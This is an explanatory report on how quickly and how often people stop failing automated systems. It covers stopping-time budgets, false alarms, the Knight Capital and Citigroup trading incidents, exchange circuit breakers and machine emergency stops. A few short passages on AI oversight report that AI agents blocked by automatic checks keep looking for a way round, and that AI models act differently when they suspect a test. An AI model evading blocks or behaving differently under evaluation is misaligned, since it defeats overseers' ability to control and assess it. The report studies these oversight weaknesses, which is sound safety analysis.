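# How often people stop misbehaving automated systems in time

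## What counts as stopping a system in time

Automated systems do a lot of work without a person directing each step. Programs place orders on stock exchanges, autopilots hold aircraft on course, and AI agents (AI models that act through tools over many steps) write and run software. In most of these settings, someone is assigned to watch the system and is able to intervene. A trader can cut a program off from the market, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot, and a factory worker can hit an emergency stop, a manual control that halts a machine's dangerous motion. Engineers and regulators rely on that person as a safeguard, and so do many plans for keeping advanced AI safe.

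The safeguard's value depends on how quickly people stop a failing system and how often they manage to stop it at all. Timing people in a simulator gives a reasonable estimate of speed. Frequency is much harder to establish, mainly because people record some cases and leave out others.

### The stopping-time test

A failure that needs a stop comes with a *time budget*: the time between the first sign that the system is misbehaving and the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. Against the budget stands the *stopping time*, which has four parts. Someone has to notice the sign, decide that it calls for a stop, and act by finding the right control and using it. Then the action has to take effect, which is rarely instant, since heavy machinery coasts and orders already in a queue still go out. With N, D, A and E for the four parts and B for the budget, a stop comes in time only if

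N + D + A + E < B.

Nuclear engineers use a similar test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s guidance on IDHEAS, a method for estimating operator error, defines a "system time window" that runs from when something breaks in the plant until the operator's action would no longer help, typically because the core or a component has been irreversibly damaged. The analyst subtracts the delay before any alarm or reading reaches the control room to get the time available, which corresponds to the time budget here. The time required is the time to detect, diagnose and decide, plus the time to carry out the action, including walking to the equipment and putting on protective gear. If the time required exceeds the time available, the analyst sets the probability of human error to 1.0, even if the operator would eventually have done the right thing.

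The time available and the time needed both vary, so a plan that relies on stopping a system needs an estimate of the probability that the stop will come in time, as well as a yes or no. In one NRC example, a reactor's steam generators lose all their feedwater. They boil dry within about an hour and a half if the plant has run at full power for 18 months, and in about two hours if it has run for one month. Some crews also take longer than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews need eight minutes on average and have ten. If one crew in five needs more than ten minutes, the plan fails a fifth of the time even when no one makes a mistake. The NRC calculates this probability separately and adds it to the probability that the crew errs in some other way.

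In practice, these estimates tend to be too optimistic. The NRC warns that people estimating how long a complex task will take focus on how it goes when nothing goes wrong, and that interruptions alone can lengthen a task by 30 to 100 percent, not counting the interruption itself. A separate NRC analysis simulated several accidents in a two-loop reactor, found the latest moment at which an operator could still act, and concluded that operators would have more time than the action needed. Even in the nuclear industry, estimating the time available and the time needed still relies on expert judgement. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop that the NRC funded to collect specialists' experience of making these estimates.

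Most of the time available to stop a system usually goes to noticing the problem, as a made-up case shows. A retailer's program starts paying refunds to the wrong customers. The first odd figure appears on a dashboard at 9:00, and the money leaves the bank for good at 9:20, leaving 20 minutes to stop it. The operator on duty is quick but has other work, and looks at the dashboard only at 9:19, with one minute left. A slow, hesitant colleague at another branch would have 19 minutes, because an alarm there sounds after one minute.

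| | Notice | Decide | Act | Take effect | Stopping time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick operator, no alarm | 19:00 | 0:20 | 0:10 | 2:00 | 21:30 | 1:30 too late |
| Slow operator, with alarm | 1:00 | 5:00 | 1:00 | 2:00 | 9:00 | 11:00 to spare |

Even if the quick operator had decided and acted instantly, the stop would still have come a minute late. Training people to react faster does little when most of the time it takes to stop a system passes before they notice that anything is wrong.

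One common reason people notice problems late is *automation complacency*, which means they monitor a system less well because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies, including laboratory experiments, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

Some systems can cause harm too quickly for a person to stop them, however closely the person watches. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes this as a "speed mismatch", in which harm arrives before a person can understand the situation and react. It gives the example of a car's fuel injection, which is too fast for anyone to supervise live. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that build and defend software, makes the same comparison by dividing the decision window by the time a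 competent person needs to review the action. If the ratio is below one, a person cannot approve each action.

Even after an alarm, people may not stop a system in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) focuses on the time between an AI monitor correctly flagging a problem and staff reviewing and fixing it. During that time, AI agents keep working at machine speed, and a surge of flags can overwhelm the reviewers. The paper warns that a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. This is a judgement about what might happen, and how long staff have will depend on what the agents can access.

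### Human stops, automatic stops, rollbacks and decisions to carry on

In a *human stop*, a person makes the decision at the time, even if an alarm prompted it. An *automatic stop* follows a preset rule or comes from another machine, with no human decision at that moment. For example, stock exchanges have *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit. People chose the limit long before, so nobody has to spend time deciding on the day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how catastrophes might unfold, adds that automated limits can interrupt an activity before anyone fully understands its causes.

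A programmed limit covers only what its designers foresaw. Manheim and Homewood argue that such limits suffice without a person only if designers have formalised every relevant scenario. They say designers do this routinely for simple machinery but cannot do it where the context changes or the system's possible actions are open-ended. Automatic blocks on AI agents also generally stop only a single action, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, and the agent keeps searching for a way round the block.

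A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier version or reverses decisions it has already made, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Under the test, an action that someone can still undo a week later has a time budget of about a week, while one that nobody can undo may have a budget of seconds. A halt alone does not undo past actions, so halting the retailer's program at 9:30 would prevent further wrong refunds but recover none of those already paid. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches (which cut off a whole system at once) and rollbacks may not work well on AI agents, especially when the agents' actions are irreversible.

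A person may also notice the fault, consider stopping the system and decide to let it run. This can be the right choice. An aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, and shutting down a faulty cooling pump may be worse than carefully keeping it running. From the outside, this decision looks the same as inattention because the system keeps running in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the person knew and when. The distinction matters because a louder alarm won't help someone who has already seen the problem.

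### False halts

A *false halt* is a stop that someone made when nothing was wrong, or one that did more harm than letting the system run would have. False halts waste work and occasionally create danger. People who have stopped a system needlessly, or heard its alarm go off when nothing was wrong, also become slower to stop it again.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured how strong this effect is in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system judged the quality of passing containers, and they had five seconds to send a container back for rework or let it go. The students were split into five groups, in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true, and they had no way to check the alarms. By the second block of 100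 decisions, the 10 percent group responded to about 16 percent of its alarms, while the 70 and 90 percent groups responded to nearly all of theirs.

In every group, the alarm system caught 80 percent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers changed only how common bad containers were. When failures are rare, even a far better alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of failures and misfires on 1 percent of normal checks. If one check in a thousand coincides with a real failure, 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten are false.

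Were the students wrong to ignore most alarms? By the rules of the experiment, no. A correct response earned two points and a wrong one cost two, which makes it sensible to ignore any alarm that is more likely false than true. Real stakes are seldom so even. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, H the harm that a stop would avert and C the cost of a needless halt, stopping pays whenever

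p > C / (C + H).

If a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a needless halt, an operator should stop the system whenever the chance of failure is above 1 percent, and one whose stops are wrong nine times in ten is acting sensibly. A long list of needless stops is therefore poor evidence that an operator is overcautious. But people may drift towards the students' habits even where the stakes call for different ones. Nautilus magazine reported that a warning siren in the town of Carnation had repeatedly sounded by mistake. A resident named Becker said that at the next alarm she would have waited to find out whether it was real, so in the terms of the test, the false alarms had lengthened her time to decide.

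Letting people check alarms against other data is a partial remedy. When Manzey and colleagues did this in a second experiment, the tendency to ignore alarms shrank dramatically. It stayed small in a third experiment that made checking more laborious, but a heavier workload changed the result in a fourth. Checking also takes time, which people may not have when they must act quickly.

### The missing denominator

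The *stop rate* is the share of failures needing a stop that a person stopped within the time budget. Automatic stops do not count, so a plant with excellent automatic protection could have a low stop rate and hardly any accidents. Calculating the rate requires the number of successful stops and the total number of failures that needed one, but almost nobody has the second number.

Suppose a system fails 1,000 times and people stop 990 of the failures in time, a stop rate of 99 percent. The other ten cause harm, and investigators write them up. The accident file then contains ten failures and no successful stops, so the stop rate appears to be zero. A second system that failed only ten times, with nobody stopping any of the failures, would leave the same file. The operators' own log of interventions makes the stop rate look too high, because it includes the 990 successes, mixed with any needless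 stops, but omits failures that nobody noticed. A famous disaster, such as the one in 2012 when software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders, shows that people can fail to stop a system in time, but not how often they succeed.

Aviation offers a real counterpart. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of an American pilots' union, estimates that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. There were about 629,000 successful jet flights per accident between 2007 and 2016, and pilots step in to manage a malfunction on roughly 20 percent of normal flights, which gives about 126,000 interventions per accident. The article divides this by 0.8 because other NASA work found that human error contributes to up to 80 percent of accidents. The result is a striking corrective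 to accident records, but it doesn't measure how often pilots stop a misbehaving system in time. Many of the malfunctions would presumably have harmed nobody if the crew had done nothing, and an accident involving human error need not be one in which a pilot failed to stop a misbehaving machine.

Accident investigators study losses and seldom see the flights that return safely. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this problem to the opposite one, which the statistician Abraham Wald dealt with in the Second World War. A military team had mapped the bullet holes on returning bombers to decide where to add armour. Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The pilots and controllers whom Holbrook and colleagues interviewed also regarded coping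 with routine disturbances as part of the job, and so hardly worth reporting, which is another reason successes are missing from the data.

Records of AI failures are skewed in the same way. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases of cases where a deployed system caused harm or drew controversy. They then dropped 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That filter is reasonable for a study of failures, but a case where the user stopped the agent in time is unlikely to pass it, or to reach the databases at all. The databases are incomplete even as lists of failures, since only six of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both.

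One way to avoid these problems is to plant the failures, so that the total number of failures is known from the start. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure that would suit such tests, which multiplies the share of cases the supervision covers by the share it detects and the share it corrects. If each share is 90 percent, the product is only 73 percent. However, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that human reviewers and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so results from planted failures plausibly overstate how much people would catch on an ordinary day.

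## Runaway trading at Knight Capital and the automatic halts on exchanges

In 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August its software began making trades that no customer had ordered, and staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

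### The eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. An older function in the router, Power Peg, had once done the same. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete, and it never retested the function. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if anyone switched it on.

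In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 on 1 August, when some early orders reached the router and an internal system started emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, each naming the router and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not intended these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the whole event. That may be slightly optimistic, since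 an engineer who opened one would still have had to ask why a function that Knight had dropped nine years earlier was producing errors.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also paid too much or received too little.

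Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms, did not display each account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were collecting in an account that held leftover positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and further orders then set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

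### Where the 45 minutes went

The SEC gave no clock times for what staff did between 9:30 and about 10:15, so any breakdown of the time taken to stop the trading is rough. Senior staff saw the positions at the open, almost immediately after the first bad trade but an hour and a half after the first email. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do about it, and part of that time on a repair that spread the fault. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that the final step, cutting off the flow of trading orders, was slow.

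Knight is therefore an exception to the usual pattern, in which most of the delay comes before anyone notices the problem. Its staff looked for the cause before disconnecting the router. The SEC found that they had no procedure for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Their choice is understandable without that guidance, because the router carried about 1 percent of all US share trading, and disconnecting it over what might have been an accounting error would presumably have upset many customers.

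Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so as a rough estimate, a stop after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but it finished the morning with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in under a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but none that covered the router.

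In October 2011, a smaller accident gave Knight a chance to find this gap. One of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Citigroup's mistyped order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London arm made a far larger error and stopped the resulting trades in about 14 minutes. The firm lost $48 million. The trading software did what the trader had told it to do, but stopping it was much the same task. Two UK regulators investigated. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets, gives a minute-by-minute account, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) covers the same morning with a focus on the firm's own soundness.

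The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked one figure on the screen, which showed minus 58,000,000 and looked right. A price feed was down, so the system had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader can override, and the rest were soft. The last item on the list was a soft warning that the system could not find the value of the whole basket because it lacked market data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A second box correctly showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

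The FCA's figures show how much of the basket the automatic limits caught.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by automatic limits during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

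Automatic limits stopped about 94 percent of the basket by value. The trader had also picked an algorithm that spreads an order over the rest of the day, so only $1.4 billion of shares had sold before the cancellation. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes.

The staff responsible for watching for such errors did not catch this one. The team that normally monitored the trading system was on leave, and another desk was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and passed none of them on. As the market fell, the desk's staff called others at the firm and read the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later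 when nobody replied.

The trader found the error by luck at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked a different trade properly. The trader saw a rapidly growing short position of $800 million where there should have been a long one of about $1 billion. The trader then found the faulty order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
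|---|---|---|
| First sign | 8:01 (emails) | 08:56 (warning box) |
| Bad orders start trading | 9:30 | 08:56:40 |
| Someone sees that something is wrong | About 9:30 | 09:07 |
| Orders stop | About 10:15 | 09:10:30 |
| Longest part of the stopping time once trading began | Deciding | Noticing |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |

Citigroup's staff took about ten minutes longer than Knight's to notice bad trades, but the firm lost much less. Its limits had blocked most of the basket, the algorithm traded slowly, and the trader who saw the odd position could trace it to a single order and cancel that order. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised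 that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turbulence of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

Exchanges also use automatic stops that apply to everyone trading rather than to one firm's orders. One of the shortest stops came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 9 percent before rebounding within minutes.

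US regulators traced the crash to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports their finding that the program aimed each minute to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, so it sold faster as trading increased, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

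At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contracts trade, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to a review of the crash from IFM (2011), the safeguard exists to break chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next one. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through. The pause came exactly as the contract reached its low for the day. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

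Five seconds is too short for a person to find out what is happening, so if the pause helped, it was probably by letting buy orders build up. One case isn't enough to show that the pause caused the recovery, because a safeguard triggered by extreme falls will sometimes trigger just as prices are about to recover anyway.

Trading in shares had no such pause that day. The rule for halting the whole stock market required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and the Dow did not fall that far. Some shares traded for as little as a cent.

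### Limits on single stocks

The SEC approved trial circuit breakers for individual stocks in June 2010 and their replacement, limit up–limit down (LULD), on 31 May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The exchanges run the system through the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which explains it in its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

For each stock, a computer averages the prices of trades over the previous five minutes and sets a price band around that average. For large companies whose shares cost more than $3, the band is normally 5 percent either way. If the average price is $25, the stock can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the best offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the best bid to buy rises to the top, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If somebody fills or cancels the order in that time, trading continues. Otherwise, it pauses for five minutes.

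The 15-second wait helps filter out false halts. In 2025, 10,763 of the 97,195 limit states (11.1 percent) led to pauses. That was up from 8,787 pauses in 2024 and averaged about 43 per trading day. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands. But its report doesn't assess which pauses were useful, so the rate of false halts can't be calculated from it.

The system's hardest day was 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the open. The SEC later counted 1,278 halts, as reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An executive at the exchange operator Bats put the number at 1,529, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp* (2016). More than four-fifths of the halts were in exchange-traded funds and similar products, which trade like shares but usually hold a basket of investments. Trading in one fund of low-volatility shares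 stopped 35 seconds after the open. By 9:48 the fund had gone through three halts, with 15 seconds of trading between one and the next.

Some safeguards may have set off others. Protections against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by these funds from trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange. InvestmentNews reports that without those shares trading, fund prices fell rapidly, which triggered the halts. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a large fund holding no shares listed on that exchange fell just as far below the value of its holdings (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*).

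How many of the halts were needless? Nobody has produced a clean count, but several findings bear on it:

- The SEC's data, as Nadig notes, show that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. A halt at that point delays a return to normal prices, although it may also protect someone from overpaying in a frantic rebound.
- Some halts came from a flaw in how the system chose its first reference price of the day. If a stock had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far from any sensible price when few people are trading. The SEC approved a switch to the previous day's closing price, in order to prevent pauses "not indicative of extraordinary volatility", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*.
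- By August 2016 the exchanges were reporting that a different reference price had cut unnecessary halts by 75 percent, in a statement covered by ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Exchanges Propose Fix to Prevent Another Wild Session* (2016). The exchanges decided for themselves which halts were unnecessary, and a percentage cut does not reveal how many there had been in the first place.

Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the fund pauses followed a spike in trading volume and a shortage of people willing to take the other side of trades. This counters the view that most of the halts were mistakes, because it suggests the limits were reacting to real disorder, even if a halt was often a poor response to it. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, blamed flaws in the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. Its members probably preferred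 that explanation, but the heads of two exchange groups had come to the same conclusion.

The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In May 2026 the committee was preparing a proposal for overnight bands, and overnight trading on the exchanges was due to begin that December.

### Halting the whole market

The rules for stopping all US share trading date from 1988, the year after the Dow fell 22.6 percent in a day. Regulators and exchanges have raised and lowered the threshold since then, and the exchanges describe the changes in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

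The first threshold was a fall of 250 points in the Dow, or about 12 percent at the time. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points by October 1997, when the breaker first triggered, but the index had risen so much that 350 points was a fall of only 4.54 percent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour, prices fell again once it resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. A halt would have been justified if trade had dried up, but SEC staff found little sign of that, so this was a fairly clear false halt.

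The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 percent, which was too high to be triggered in the flash crash. Under the rules adopted in 2012, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

The 7 percent halt triggered four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

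| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) worked as a mechanism. Software checked the S&P 500 every second, and the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The MWCB Working Group judged the halts timely. Every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

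CME, which trades futures on the same index, did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff had to stop trading by hand. The New York Stock Exchange had opened a conference call before the index's fall reached 7 percent, and somebody announced the halt on the call, so the staff did not have to detect the halt themselves or decide whether to stop trading. They still took about a minute each time, and over the four days traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

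It is less certain whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group, whose members came from the exchanges that run the halts and the large firms that trade on those exchanges, concluded that the halts appeared to do so without causing harm. Its report is not quite consistent, however. According to its conclusions, volatility in general returned to January's level after the halts, but in its discussion of the data, only funds settled near that calm level, and volatility otherwise stayed at about the level of the rest of that turbulent spring.

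Academic studies are also mildly favourable. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study of the same four halts, found that on average returns stabilised and trading costs fell after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The four halts all happened within ten days, during the same crisis, so it's hard to know how prices would have moved without them.

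### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A halt could make a fall worse if traders expect it and hurry to sell first, which economists call the magnet effect. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited some evidence from China, where selling had intensified as markets neared a 7 percent limit and traders tried to sell before the market closed. The subcommittee suggested raising the first US threshold to about 10 percent.

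The MWCB Working Group replied with evidence from March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell by as much as 6.07 percent but turned back before reaching 7 percent. On 16 March, after the first halt, it fell by as much as 12.18 percent but turned back before reaching 13 percent. On the other days with halts, it fell past 7 percent once trading resumed and stopped falling at levels unrelated to any threshold. The one person who had sat on both bodies agreed that the threshold should stay at 7 percent. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* gives more direct support for the reply, reporting that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts.

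This is reasonable evidence that a 15-minute halt does not cause a rush to sell, but it rests on very few cases. The halt of 16 March came one second after the open, so there was no approach to the threshold to study, and two others came within six minutes of the open. The market drifted down towards the threshold over a couple of hours only on 18 March. The Chinese example may be a better guide to the 20 percent threshold, because a trader who expects the market to close for the day has more reason to sell first than one who expects a 15-minute halt. No US market has reached that threshold since the exchanges set it, and the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

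### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also roll back trades by cancelling them afterwards. In March 2020, some options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them. CME cancelled none of the 4,400 futures contracts that traded in the minute before its staff stopped trading. Investors who traded just too late on the same day could therefore have their trades cancelled in the options market but not in the futures market.

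Cancelling a trade can harm the person on the other side, who may already have acted on it. If an investor buys shares in a crash and sells them at a profit, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the investor will have sold shares they did not own. This risk can discourage people from buying in a falling market, when buyers are most needed. The official report on the flash crash, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash*, found that uncertainty about which trades exchanges would cancel can affect people's willingness to trade.

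Exchanges have responded by making cancellation more predictable. In 2016 the three largest US exchange groups planned to harmonise their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, as Markets Media reported. Under a more recent rule at NYSE National, a halt officially starts when the stock's main exchange declares it, even if the message reaches others late. This lets exchanges work out afterwards which trades should stand, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Fine-Tunes Trading Pauses*.

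Rollback did not save either firm from losing money. Knight had to absorb the losses on billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost $48 million on its sales.

### What the rules require of trading firms

The main US rule is the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop orders before they leave the firm if they are erroneous or would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not specifically require a manual kill switch, but in the Knight case the SEC also counted the lack of guidance on when to disconnect as a violation, so a broker without such guidance is taking a legal risk. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under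 the rule.

EU law is more explicit about the kill switch. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could not do this quickly on the morning of 1 August.

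In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules require firms to put suitable limits on their trading systems and prevent them from sending erroneous orders. The Citigroup case was the first enforcement action under those rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The two UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

Being able to cancel orders immediately shortens only the last two stages of stopping a system, which are acting and waiting for the action to take effect. Knight's staff spent most of the firm's 45 minutes deciding what to do, and most of Citigroup's 14 minutes passed before anyone noticed the problem, so a faster way to cancel orders would not have helped either firm much on its own.

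## Emergency stops on machines and operators in plant control rooms

Designers of industrial machinery try to spare workers the kind of decision that delayed Knight's staff. An emergency stop is usually a red button on a yellow background. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires a design that lets a worker press it without first considering the effects.

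A single action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must work in every operating mode, override the machine's other functions and stay in effect until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. With a well-designed button, the operator therefore needs almost no time to decide and very little to act, but it still takes time to notice the danger and for the machine to come to rest.

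### Cutting the power or braking first

Designers choose between two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts unless it has a mechanical brake. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors brake, then cuts it when the machine is still. A heavy roller that would coast for 20 seconds without power might stop in two if its motor brakes it, so a category 1 stop would be safer for someone whose sleeve is caught. A category 0 stop is better if the motor's electronics have failed, because it doesn't depend on them for braking.

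Some equipment has to stay powered during an emergency stop. Certain machine tools hold the workpiece with an electromagnet, and cutting its power could throw the piece across the workshop. ISO gives these magnetic chucks as an example of equipment that may need to keep running. *E-Stop*, a page by the industrial sensor maker Leuze, similarly distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, from "E-Off", which cuts off the energy supply.

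A worker can press an emergency stop without weighing the consequences only because the machine's designer has already considered them. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Most factory machines are safer stopped than moving, so an unnecessary press loses some production but seldom hurts anyone.

### Why the button is only a backup

ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it in place of guards or other safety functions. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), more plainly called it a "backup measure (e.g. in case of failure)".

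ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, sets the order in which designers should reduce risk. They first try to remove the hazard, for instance by making a gap too narrow for a finger. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. The emergency stop belongs to the second step, but only as a complement to the guards. ISO's draft revision of the standard keeps the heading "Safeguarding and complementary risk reduction measures".

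Unlike a fence, an emergency stop protects a worker only after somebody has noticed the danger. In *The Use of Safety Devices and Safety Controls*, a 1980s handbook chapter from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Etherton applies the same reasoning to sirens, warning lights and chains hung in front of a hazard. Etherton considers them ineffective as primary safeguards because they neither hold the person back nor stop the machine.

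### How far a hand travels while a machine stops

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain signals the machine to stop. The machine takes a moment to do so, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that the hand can't reach the danger first. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), known as ISO 13855, covers the positioning of such devices. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for the minimum distance S:

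S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z.

K is the body's approach speed, set at 2,000 millimetres per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for a walking person. T is the total response time, from the breaking of the beam to the end of dangerous motion. D<sub>DS</sub> is the distance somebody can reach past the device before it detects them, and Z is any further margin the installation needs.

The previous version of the formula had a single allowance, C, in place of the last two terms. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres for curtains that detect hands and fingers, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. Take a curtain with d = 30 that responds in 0.02 seconds, fitted to a press that stops in 0.13 seconds. Then

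S = 2,000 × 0.15 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 300 + 128 = 428 mm.

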